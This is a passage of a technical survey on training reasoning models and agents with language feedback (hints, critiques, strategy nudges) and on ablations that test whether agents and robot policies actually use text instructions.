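Suppose one hint leads to one right answer in eight and another to three in eight. The estimated chances of a mixed group are 0.66 and 0.98, so the second hint looks better by this measure. But if the reliance per word fragment is 0.03 for the first hint and 0.3 for the second, the final scores are 0.59 and 0.36, and HiLL chooses the first hint.

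The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, without hints.

| Training method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints helped even without the penalty, but the reasoner then relied on them more and more during training. Adding the penalty made the hints shorter, with fewer formulas, and raised accuracy slightly further.

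HiLL also penalises hints that contain the answer or important intermediate results, but its filter can miss some. In one published example, the question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint describes "a result just above 25".

Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO. Xia and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of steps, so GRPO had much less computing time. A fairer baseline would be GRPO with enough additional answers per question to match the other method's computing time.

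### Critique-GRPO: correcting failed answers

A critique can help the model repair an answer it has already written, whereas a hint helps it start again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, first tested this on a Qwen model that had stopped improving under GRPO and still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. They gave it one of three kinds of feedback on those failures and asked it to try again.

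| Feedback | Failed questions then solved |
|---|---|
| "The solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, with the correct answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The correct answer alone apparently did not help, even though the model could have copied it. The critiques were much more useful, which fits the theory of language feedback described earlier, in which locating the first mistake greatly shrinks the search. But a critique from a stronger model can also contain much of the solution.

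The training method Critique-GRPO generates revised answers only when all the original ones fail. It adds some of the revised answers to the group of original answers, preferring correct ones, and trains the model to produce them from the question alone, without the failed answer or the critique.

A corrected answer may contain words that the model would hardly ever write without the critique. Ordinary updates can give such words very little weight, so the method replaces a word's probability π in the update with

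π / ( π + γ )

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the update pushes up a word with a probability of 1% almost as strongly as one with a probability of 90%. Using π alone would make the second push 90 times as strong.

On eight tests, the Qwen model's average score was 41.2% with standard GRPO, 42.7% with an improved version, and 47.1% with Critique-GRPO and step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o. When the single sentence "The solution is incorrect" replaced those critiques, the average was 44.6%. So almost half of the improvement over the better baseline came from telling the model only that it was wrong and giving it another try.

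The way the model learned from corrected answers also mattered a lot. Adding these answers to training without special treatment raised the average by only 0.6 points. Choosing better answers added another 0.7, and the formula for unlikely words then added 3.1.

A stronger critic doesn't seem necessary. When a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters wrote its own critiques, it reached 68.1%, compared with 68.3% with GPT-4o's critiques and 63.8% with standard GRPO.

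### GOLF: learning from several failures at once

Eight failed solutions may contain different mistakes, and some may contain useful steps. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that puts all the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for new answers. If any new answer is correct, GOLF swaps a correct one for one of the failed answers in the group. As in Critique-GRPO, the model learns to give this answer when it sees only the question. GOLF also trains the model to fix wrong answers when it has feedback.

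The researchers tested GOLF on competition mathematics with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two AIME sets contain 30 questions each.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.1% | 38.0% | 78.6% |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.5% | 37.9% | 77.6% |
| GOLF | 58.5% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

In GOLF's comparison, Critique-GRPO did no better than GRPO overall, although its own paper reports a clear advantage for the same model. The original experiments let the model reason at length before answering, while GOLF's did not. GOLF's comparison also used the simpler kind of critique that includes the correct answer. The benefit of critiques may therefore depend on the setup.

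Both sources of feedback helped GOLF. Removing the other failed answers lowered its average mathematics performance by 6.6%, and removing the critiques lowered it by 4.9%. On programming problems, where the feedback included error messages and failed tests, GOLF solved 47.7% and GRPO solved 44.1%.

In tests on open-ended chat, adding corrected answers to every group of answers worked much worse than adding them only when the original answers did badly. Once the model can earn reward by itself, it apparently learns better from its own answers.

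### HeRL: turning a checklist into advice

Many tasks don't have a single correct answer. For example, a medical reply might need to mention a warning sign, recommend a test and avoid jargon. Developers can list such criteria and reward an answer for the weighted share it meets. An answer that meets criteria worth half the total weight gets 0.5, but the score doesn't show which criteria it missed.

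*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HeRL. The model writes seven answers, and GPT-4o mini checks each against a list of criteria. HeRL takes the best answer that misses at least one criterion and prompts the model to revise it, stating in words which criteria it missed. HeRL then adds the revision to the group of answers.

The original answer also gets a bonus of 5% of the improvement. If the original scores 0.6 and the revision scores 0.9, the original's reward rises to 0.615. This favours answers that the model can easily improve.

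HeRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all six tests of instruction-following, writing and medicine, with each of three models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on a medical test rose from 30.5% to 34.3%. The method needs good checklists, which take a lot of work to write, and the ones HeRL uses don't change as the model improves.

These tasks give partial credit, so groups in which every answer gets the same reward are less common than in mathematics. The experiments show that advice can improve training, but they are therefore weaker evidence that it helps a model that never earns a reward.

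### NudgeRL: a few words to change the approach

Hints don't have to come from a model that can solve the problem. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, had GPT-4o mini write two short strategy suggestions for each problem, such as "Generating functions". In their method, NudgeRL, each attempt has a 50% chance of including one of these suggestions, chosen at random. On about a third of a sample of the problems, GPT-4o mini failed all 16 of its attempts, but its suggestions were still useful.

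NudgeRL trains the model on the prompts it received. A second, smaller part of the update also makes successful answers more likely when the model is given the question alone. On four mathematics tests, the average was 59.8% with this part, 56.0% without it and 55.7% for GRPO. Making this part five times as strong lowered the average to 53.6%.

The method also gives slightly more credit to answers from strategies that succeed more often. Its advantage, before scaling, is

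*A* = ( *r* − *r̄*_z ) + 1.1 × ( *r̄*_z − *r̄* )

where *r̄*_z is the average reward for attempts with the same suggestion. If one suggestion succeeds half the time and the overall average is 0.25, a correct answer under that suggestion gets 0.5 + 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.775, compared with 0.75 in GRPO. A correct answer always ranks above a wrong one.

With eight attempts per problem, NudgeRL averaged 48.9% on a wider set of five tests. GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight attempts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. NudgeRL therefore matched GRPO's best result with about a third of the training compute.

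On one geometry problem, the GRPO-trained model failed all 32 attempts. Only one attempt used the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners. The NudgeRL model used the formula much more often and solved the problem six times.

### Cog-DRIFT: making the question easier

A designer can also change the question itself. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rewrote hard mathematics questions to include four possible answers, ten possible answers, or part of the answer, such as "1__" for 101. The model still has to write out the answer, not just a letter. Each problem starts with four choices. When the model gets it right at least half the time, the system moves the problem to the next format, and finally to the original question.

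The four-choice format produces reward immediately, but much of it is for guessing. Before training, the model got 33.8% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even if the model guessed at random, about 90% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones. Those groups would have nonzero advantages that don't reflect good reasoning. Rewards for lucky guesses are false positives, so it is important to move to harder formats, where guessing succeeds less often.

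The researchers trained two models on problems that Qwen had failed 64 times in a row. The table shows their accuracy on hard problems of this kind and their average score on five other tests.

| Model and training | Hard problems | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 6.4% | 39.4% |
| Qwen, Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 47.1% |
| Llama, before training | 0% | 15.9% |
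| Llama, GRPO | 0% | 11.3% |
| Llama, Cog-DRIFT | 8.6% | 19.6% |

Llama learned nothing from the hard problems when trained with GRPO, which matches the theory. Qwen improved even without easier versions of the problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen either had a few lucky successes or showed its known tendency to improve even under uninformative rewards. A result on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a hint was necessary. Training only on hard problems with GRPO also made both models worse at other tasks.

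Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen always failed, GPT-5.4 judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. The researchers kept only the 958 problems for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the answer key. Before writing hints for a problem that a model never solves, a designer should check that the problem has a solution and that the answer key is right.

### Moving the skill to the bare question

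These methods disagree about which prompt the model should learn from after a hint has helped it succeed.

| Method | Text that helps the model | Prompt used in the update |
|---|---|---|
| HiLL | A hint | Question with the hint |
| Critique-GRPO | A failed answer and its critique | Question alone |
| GOLF | All failed answers and their critiques | Question alone, with separate practice at corrections |
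| HeRL | A failed answer and the criteria it missed | Question with this text |
| NudgeRL | A strategy suggestion | Both |
| Cog-DRIFT | Possible answers or part of the answer | The easier version, then the original |

If the hint stays in the prompt during training, the model may only learn to use hints. Removing it makes the model practise answering without hints, as it will have to do later, but the answer may contain steps that make no sense without the hint. For example, if the hint gave away a number, the model could learn to state that number without working it out.

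*Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, removes the hint so that the model won't depend on it. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the advice from the update in their HeRL experiments, performance fell below ordinary reinforcement learning in six of nine comparisons. On a writing test, one Qwen model scored 83.9% with ordinary training, 66.2% with the advice left out of the update, and 85.3% with it kept in.

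GOLF and Critique-GRPO did well with the advice removed, but neither paper reports the same method with the advice kept in. The NudgeRL result suggests that both sides could be right, since a weak push towards the bare question helped but a strong one hurt. Critique-GRPO's special treatment of unlikely words also shows that the details of this step can matter more than adding corrected answers.

The studies also disagree about how much a hint should reveal. Lee and colleagues gave the model the first 5 to 25% of a correct solution, but none of the five lengths they tried beat plain GRPO on average across the two AIME sets. Giving the two most effective of five strategy suggestions for each problem worked worse than giving random ones, and slightly worse than GRPO. HiLL, by contrast, benefited from choosing the best hint. But it gives hints only for questions the reasoner always fails, and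 its score penalises reliance on the hint, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also reveals part of the solution, but only for problems the model hasn't solved. It accepts a guided answer only if that answer earns a higher reward than every unguided answer to the same problem, so that guidance doesn't replace unguided practice that already works.

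### Whether the gains last

In Prompt Driven Exploration's coding test, standard training started behind but finished ahead. *Teach to Learn* (2026) also found that an early lead may not last. A Qwen model given several hints per failed question improved faster at first, but its accuracy without hints later declined. With one hint per failed question, it improved more slowly but kept improving.

The paper attributes this to the growing influence of hinted answers. A question the model can't solve alone gives no training signal without a hint but may keep giving a strong one with it. The resulting updates often had little in common with those that improved unaided answers, with the two gradients nearly at right angles.

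The paper's method, HATCH, therefore reduces the weight of hinted answers over time. It calculates

*p* = *N* / ( *N* + *P* )

where *N* is the share of questions the model always fails and *P* is the share it sometimes solves, both smoothed over recent batches. In the simplest version, the advantages of hinted answers are multiplied by *p*. If the model always fails 60% of the questions and sometimes solves 20%, the weight is 0.75. When these shares reach 10% and 40%, it is 0.2.

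HATCH beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points on three models. In HATCH's test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, HiLL scored 5.7%, compared with 5.4% for GRPO and 6.1% for QuESTA, an older method that adds partial solutions to questions. HiLL's advantage over fixed hints may therefore not hold for every model.

GOLF provides the clearest evidence of a lasting gain. On a chat test, it reached the baseline's final score in less than half the steps and then levelled off at a higher one. But GOLF's chat tasks used another model's judgement as the reward, so they don't show that the same would happen on problems a model never solves. With Cog-DRIFT, accuracy kept rising as problems moved to harder formats, but levelled off when the mixture of formats was fixed. With 128 attempts per question, the trained Qwen model solved one more question out of 30 on each AIME set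 than the original model, a gain of 3.3 percentage points.

Xia and colleagues tested HiLL every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score. That score shows the model's peak performance, but not whether the gain lasted. A designer could check this by giving HiLL and GRPO the same computing time and plotting their accuracy on questions without hints until both stop improving.

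## Testing whether the agent needs to understand the words

A hint about factoring helps a language model only if the model has already learned what factoring is. When an agent learns what words mean from scratch, it is harder to tell why text helped. The *Civilization II* agent described earlier kept about half of its improvement when Branavan and colleagues shuffled the words of its manual, so about half of the improvement didn't come from reading the manual.

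A designer can find out how much the meaning of the text contributes by replacing the text with something meaningless, training the agent again and measuring how much performance drops. This test is a *semantic ablation*. An ablation, in machine learning, is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed.

### Replacing the words and nothing else

The procedure has four steps:

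1. Train the agent with the real text.
2. Train a second agent with a meaningless substitute, keeping the network, the reward and the number of training steps the same.
3. Compare how quickly the two agents learn the training tasks.
4. Compare them on tasks, instructions or rules that neither agent has met.

Arbitrary codes may work as well as sentences in training, as with the coffee robot's five fixed instructions. The last step can reverse that result, because the agent may already know the words in a new sentence but can't use a new code.

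The choice of substitute matters too. One option is a *hash*, a number that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one word gives an unrelated hash.

| Substitute | What the agent can still use | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A hash or number for each whole text | Whether two texts are identical | Which words they share |
| A code for each word | Which words recur, and in what order | Anything a pretrained model knows about the words |
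| The same words, shuffled | Which words occur | Their order |
| Random, irrelevant words | A larger network and some noise | All the information |
| No text | Nothing | All the information, and often part of the network |

Removing the text may hurt an agent's performance only because it also makes the network smaller. A drop in performance when the text is replaced with hashes comes from losing something about the text's content.

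### Playing text adventures with hashes

In a text adventure game such as *Zork I*, the player reads that there is a large oriental rug in the living room, types "move rug" and discovers a trap door. A person could hardly play if the game replaced every text with a hash. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether a reinforcement-learning agent could play under those conditions.

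Their agent used one network to turn the game's description into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each possible action. A third network estimated the return of each action. At every step, the agent received a list of the actions that would work. The researchers trained it for 100,000 steps on each of 12 games, with three runs per game.

In the hashed version, the hash of each text selected a list of random numbers that stayed fixed throughout training. A third version kept the real actions but reduced the description to the location's name. In a fourth, the agent received the real text and also had to work out which action had come between two consecutive descriptions. This task, *action prediction*, encourages the network to keep information about what happened in the game.

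The table shows scores as a share of each game's maximum, averaged over the 12 games.

| Version | Final score | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hashes | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Location name only | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Real text with action prediction | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The agent with hashes had a lower final score than the agent with real text in only one game, *Zork I*. But nearly all of its higher average comes from *Pentari*, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 and the agent with real text scored 26.5, so these results don't show that hashes are better. Without *Pentari*, both agents would average about 0.20. Yao and colleagues also ran each game once with random events that varied between episodes, and both agents then averaged about 0.17.

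The agent did need to tell situations apart. When it saw only the location name, it reached scores almost as high but couldn't repeat them reliably, because it couldn't distinguish a living room with the trap door open from one with it closed.

Memorising was easy in this setup because the agent played the same game repeatedly, most events were fixed, and the list of valid actions was short. The researchers also left out games in which the agent with real text never scored. Understanding the text might have mattered most in those games, because an agent that gets no reward has nothing to memorise.

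### Carrying words from one game to another

Yao and colleagues then moved the agents from *Zork I* to *Zork III*, a similar game with a maximum score of 7. They froze the networks that encoded the text and retrained the rest for 10,000 steps. The agent that read hashes scored about 0.3. It was in effect starting from scratch, because nothing learned from hashes in one game applies to the next. The agent trained with action prediction scored about 1. The best agent trained only on *Zork III* reached just 0.4 or so, even after 100,000 steps.

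The ordinary agent, which read the real text, did worse than the one that read hashes. Its encoder had learned only what helped to predict rewards in *Zork I*, and Yao and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to them. When they plotted its encodings of *Zork I*, situations the agent had never reached appeared apart from familiar ones, even when both took place in the living room. With action prediction, the encodings were grouped by what the situations described, so unreached and familiar ones were mixed together.

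Real text therefore helped in the new game only when training favored preserving the text's meaning. This evidence comes from only one pair of games, and the agents trained to predict actions also received a novelty bonus. In *Zork I*, the three agents with this bonus reached maximum scores of 54, 94 and 113, while no other agent got past 55. Some of the better transfer may come from having explored more of the game rather than from how the network represented the words.

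### Numbering the goals

Hashing had little effect on agents that received rewards from the game. Mu and colleagues ran a similar test on two agents that use language to explore: L-AMIGo, whose teacher proposes descriptions as goals, and L-NovelD, which earns a bonus for new descriptions. They replaced each description with a number, so "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2.

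Using sentences instead of numbers made no significant difference for L-NovelD, but it raised L-AMIGo's score by 0.20, or 32%. The researchers had expected the sentences' meaning to help because a student that can already go to the yellow door should find it easier to learn to go to the red one.

Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping many states under one description. That fits L-NovelD, but their figures suggest that L-AMIGo benefited mostly from the meaning of the sentences. L-AMIGo scored 0.84 overall with sentences, so it must have scored about 0.64 with numbers, compared with 0.57 for the original AMIGo. Replacing the sentences with numbers therefore removed roughly three quarters of L-AMIGo's gain over AMIGo.

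Replacing messages with numbers also preserves some of their meaning. The game still sends message 1 whenever the agent reaches a red door, wherever that door is and whatever else is in the room. The numbers therefore still group states the way the game's designers chose.

### Giving captions to the wrong scenes

Tam and colleagues removed this grouping as well. In one of their methods, a network learns to predict the simulator's caption for each camera image. The agent receives a bonus when the network gives the correct caption a low probability, which usually means the scene is unfamiliar.

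The control version used a fixed random rule to assign captions to images. Images that looked alike tended to get the same caption, whether or not they showed the same situation. The number of categories and the frequency of each caption stayed about the same, but the categories no longer matched anything meaningful.

On the easiest task, lifting an object, the agent with shuffled captions learned faster than one using random network distillation on the raw images. On the harder tasks of putting an object somewhere and finding a toy in a house, the agent with shuffled captions failed, and the one with real captions did better. Fewer categories were enough for the easy task, but the harder ones needed categories that matched real situations.

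The captions also had the advantage of describing whether and how the agent was interacting with an object, which is what it needed to explore to lift and place things. Language doesn't have this advantage in general, and equally meaningful captions about the colour of the walls would probably help less.

An agent can benefit from labels that are wrong, as long as they distinguish one object from another. *Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a memory made of words. CLIP, the image-and-text model described earlier, picked words for each image, and a frozen language model kept track of them. In one task, the agent saw a ball or a key, walked down a corridor and had to choose the matching object at the end. CLIP mostly labelled the ball "miner" and the key "narrow". Because the labels differed, the agent could still remember which object it had seen. It performed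 as well as DreamerV3, a strong method that doesn't use words, and learned faster.

Performance dropped sharply when Paischer and colleagues used an arbitrary mapping from images to words. They take this as evidence that meaning matters, but their original mapping also gave the ball an unrelated word, "miner". Performance may have dropped because the arbitrary mapping didn't reliably give the two objects different words. They could have separated these explanations by assigning each object its own fixed, meaningless word.

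### A description that nonsense could replace

To make descriptions useful, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added coloured floor tiles to a grid world in *BabyAI++*. One colour might be a trap that ends the episode, while another might send the agent backwards when it tries to move forwards. The effects of the colours change between episodes, and a text describes what each colour does. The researchers left some pairs of colours and effects out of training and included them in the final test.

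Researchers trained an agent to reach a red ball using one type of network, FiLM, in which the text scales and shifts the features that the network computes from the image. They then replaced the descriptions with several kinds of nonsense.

| Text | Success on training pairs | Success with new pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Random sentences in mock Latin | 93.2% | 83.9% |
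| Random irrelevant words | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 92.5% | 84.2% |
| Real descriptions | 94.1% | 85.5% |

On the training pairs, mock Latin produced almost 80% of the improvement that real descriptions did. Cao and colleagues suggest that random text helps the agent explore by adding variety to its behaviour. When new pairs were included, real descriptions were 0.9 percentage points better than no text, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. The researchers acknowledge that the agents had not achieved true language grounding.

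In an easier version of the task, text made generalisation worse. Without text, success fell from 95.8% on the training pairs to 93.7% in the final test. With FiLM and real descriptions, it fell from 98.6% to 85.5%. Cao and colleagues think the network memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words meant.

On a harder task, a different network, which matches each description to the tiles it applies to, succeeded 68.3% of the time in the final test, compared with 52.1% for the agent without text. The improvement may come from understanding the descriptions, but the researchers don't report testing that network with nonsense text.

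### Fighting monsters under new rules

An agent can often reach a red ball without knowing what the tiles do. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) created *RTFM* ("Read to Fight Monsters"), a game that an agent can't win reliably without reading. In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. A document states that goblins belong to this order and that "fanatical" weapons defeat fire monsters. The map contains a fire goblin, a poison bat and two weapons, one of which is a fanatical sword. The agent has to pick up that sword and then attack the goblin, and it loses the game if it gets into any other fight.

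The game draws new rules for every episode, and the rules in the final test never appear in training. An agent that guesses both the weapon and the monster wins 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. An agent that identifies the right monster but guesses the weapon wins 50% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues compared three networks on the simplest version of the game. Their own network, txt2π, uses the text to filter what it extracts from the map, and the map to filter what it extracts from the text.

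| Network | Training rules | New rules | New rules, larger map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network with text added | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| FiLM | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| txt2π | 84% | 83% | 66% |

The first two results are close to the two guessing rates. Zhong and colleagues found that weaker versions of txt2π often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster, which explains the 50% figure. The full txt2π won far more than 50% of the time on unseen rules, so it must have used the document.

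The agent didn't need to know what a goblin is, because the map and the document used the same word for each monster and the agent could match them. In a simpler game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, the rules used bare letters, such as "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a". Networks that read these rules also handled new rules.

Replacing the whole document with a hash would force the agent to guess, because a new set of rules would produce a hash it had never seen. But replacing each word with its own code, in both the document and the map, would probably make little difference to a network that learns its words from scratch. The agent has to understand how the sentences connect the symbols.

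### Delivering a message with an unfamiliar manual

In *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) prevented the agent from relying on identical words in the text and on the map. In their game, Messenger, the agent has to fetch a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The objects on the map are symbols that have nothing in common with the text. People wrote the descriptions in the manual, and they might call the same object a plane, a jet or a "flying machine". An object can be the enemy in one game and the goal in another.

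The researchers' network, EMMA, learns which description belongs to which object. It gives each object a list of numbers *q* and each description *j* a list *k*ⱼ, both of length *d*. The weight of description *j* for that object is

γⱼ = e^(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ e^(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

If the three exponents are 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. EMMA combines the contents of the descriptions in these proportions and passes the result to the rest of the network in place of the object's symbol. The policy can therefore learn to avoid whatever the manual describes as an enemy, without learning about mages and planes separately.

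A pretrained language model encodes the sentences, but EMMA learns the link between sentences and symbols from reward alone. In the training games, the mage, the sword and the orb always appear together, so an agent can't tell which symbol is the mage from how often words and symbols occur together, and has to rely on reward.

The table shows win rates in the easiest stage, where the objects don't move. An object that serves as the message or goal in an unseen game never had that role in training.

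| What the agent uses | Training games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| A code listing each object's role, without text | 89% | 18% |
| The manual, read by txt2π | 98% | 2.5% |
| The manual, matched to objects by word counts | 84% | 66% |
| The manual, read by EMMA | 88% | 85% |
| The manual, with the correct matches supplied | 97% | 97% |

In the training games, the agent with the code did about as well as EMMA, but in unseen games it won 18% and EMMA won 85%. txt2π had the best training score, yet in unseen games it did worse than random play, which won 7.8%. It had received the same manual as EMMA, so having meaningful text didn't ensure that it learned to read.

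The agent with the code was given every object's role but still failed, because it had memorised what to do for each combination of objects and roles. An agent with a label attached directly to each object, such as "enemy", might have generalised as well as the agent with the text, but Hanjie and colleagues didn't test this. Their result shows that an agent needs information in a form it can recombine, such as English.

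In the hardest stage, two mages may differ only in how they move, and the manual states that "the fleeing mage is the goal". EMMA won 10% of unseen games at this stage, while the agent given the correct matches won 80%. EMMA had learned the names of objects but had trouble connecting words such as "fleeing" to movements across several frames.

### Operating a robot with arbitrary commands

All of these agents learned through reinforcement. *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a pretrained model that controlled a robot arm through prompts. Its weights didn't change, so the experiment shows what a model can do with words it already understands, not what an agent can learn from reward.

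The model moved the arm with six commands, each shifting the gripper a few centimetres in one direction. The researchers varied whether the commands had meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, and whether the prompt explained the effect of each command. The task was to put a block or a banana on a plate, with 20 trials for each version.

When commands had written explanations, arbitrary symbols worked nearly as well as meaningful names. The model could use meaningful names without explanations, but less efficiently. With arbitrary symbols and no explanations, the model could try each command and compare the images before and after, but it succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials. It identified 23.3% of the commands correctly, compared with about 17% (one in six) for random guessing.

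Names can therefore be replaced if the text defines them, as with the letters in the rock-paper-scissors game. But a pretrained model couldn't easily work out the definitions from a few attempts. An agent in training has much more time. Yao and colleagues' agent had 100,000 steps to learn what followed each hashed command, whereas Chen and colleagues limited each episode to 50 steps.

### When meaning should matter

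An agent can learn to use an arbitrary code, such as a hash, only through experience. It acts while the code is present and learns from the resulting rewards what to do when the code appears again. If this happens often enough for every code, hashes should work as well as sentences. Meaning should therefore matter in three situations: when the agent hasn't found any reward yet, when the instruction is new, or when the text contains facts that the agent can't learn from experience.

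Some part of the training system has to supply the meaning, but it doesn't have to be the policy. L-NovelD worked as well with numbers as with words because the game had already sorted the states into useful groups. When Tam and colleagues scrambled groups of this kind, the agent failed on the harder tasks.

If an untrained policy has to read the text itself, it may need to train on easier games first, even when the text contains all the information needed to win. EMMA couldn't learn the Messenger games with moving objects unless it had first practised with stationary ones. On the full version of RTFM, which has moving monsters and longer chains of reasoning, txt2π won only 23% of games when it trained on that version from the start. When it trained on a series of easier versions first, it won 65%, and 55% under new rules.

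Gemini's results show that the meaning of text can guide a model without any reward. But the evidence for pretrained policies is incomplete, because none of these experiments compares real text with codes while a pretrained policy is being trained and has not yet had its first success. The 12 text games don't provide this comparison, since the agent with real text scored in all of them.

Messenger provides the best evidence that understanding words helps agents follow new instructions. In games with moving objects, EMMA still won 75% of the time when the manual used synonyms it hadn't met in training, compared with 8.5% for the agent that matched words by counting them. Hill and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit from a pretrained language model, which helped an agent trained on computer-generated commands follow instructions in people's own words.

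An agent has to understand the words to follow new instructions, but it won't necessarily learn what they mean. txt2π in Messenger, FiLM in BabyAI++ and the ordinary text agent in *Zork III* all did poorly in new situations when given real text. A network may memorise sentences if that is enough to solve its training tasks. The designer can make memorising harder by using many combinations of words, as in RTFM, or choose a network that processes each description separately, as EMMA does.

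RTFM is a good example of a task where some facts are available only in the text, since its rules change before the agent could learn them by trial and error. Messenger offers a more direct test. When Hanjie and colleagues deleted one random description from each manual in the games with moving objects, EMMA's win rate fell from 85% to 33%. Adding a description of an object that wasn't in the game lowered it only to 78%.

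An agent needs the text when it can't succeed without the facts in it or discover them quickly enough by itself. In BabyAI++, the text contained new and relevant facts because the colours changed their effects between episodes, but the agent could usually reach the ball without knowing those effects. With the robot commands, Gemini could in principle have discovered what each symbol did, but it rarely did so in the time it had.

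Before running a full semantic ablation, a designer can train an agent without text to see how much reading could help. In BabyAI++, such an agent succeeded 84.6% of the time in the final test, so reading could have added at most 15.4 percentage points. In the simplest version of RTFM, guessing wins 25% of games, so reading could add up to 75 points.

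## Testing whether a robot policy follows the instruction or the scene

Vision-language-action models learn a lot about words in pretraining, but a robot policy built on one can still act without using its instruction. Most of the policies in this section learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction, rather than by reinforcement learning. The way researchers record these demonstrations often makes the instruction unnecessary.

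### When the image gives away the task

Suppose that in every demonstration of "make coffee" the cup starts beside the machine, and in every demonstration of "wash the cup" it starts in the sink. A robot trained on these demonstrations can copy all of them correctly by using a *visual shortcut*, which is to check where the cup is and ignore the instruction. If someone then asks it to wash a cup that starts beside the machine, it will probably make coffee.

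Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the shortcut with the formula

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) = *H*(ℓ | *v*) − *H*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

Here *v* is the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. *H*(ℓ | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known, and *I* measures how much the instruction then helps predict the action. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If each scene has only one task, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is zero, so the instruction can't improve the prediction.

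Other features of the data favour the image over the instruction. One demonstration can contain thousands of images but only one instruction, as Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA*. Audits of robot datasets have found highly repetitive instructions, according to *VLA Grounder* (2026).

To measure the shortcut, Lian and colleagues trained policies on images alone. On 24 simulated household tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, and a policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four sets of ten simulated tasks. In the Object set, each task has its own arrangement of objects. In the Spatial set, the tasks share a goal but differ in where the objects start. In the Goal set, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.

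| LIBERO set | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long (longer tasks) | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A high score on the first three sets is therefore very weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. The 9.8% on the Goal set is about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

### Leaving the instruction blank

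Training a second policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often blank the instruction given to an already trained one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests five policies this way, including the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT. The table shows success rates for three of them.

| Policy | Object set, with instruction | Object set, blank | Goal set, with instruction | Goal set, blank |
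|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.2% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 12.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT depended on the instruction mainly when the scene didn't reveal the task. A designer who tested it with blank instructions on only one kind of scene would reach the wrong conclusion about the policy as a whole.

The other two policies' success rates fell more on the Object set, but this doesn't show that they follow the instruction more closely. A policy may fail because it has never received an empty instruction. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, fell from 89.2% success on the Object set to no successes in 500 attempts, even though the layout still indicated the task.

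Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do the task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Scrambling the instruction

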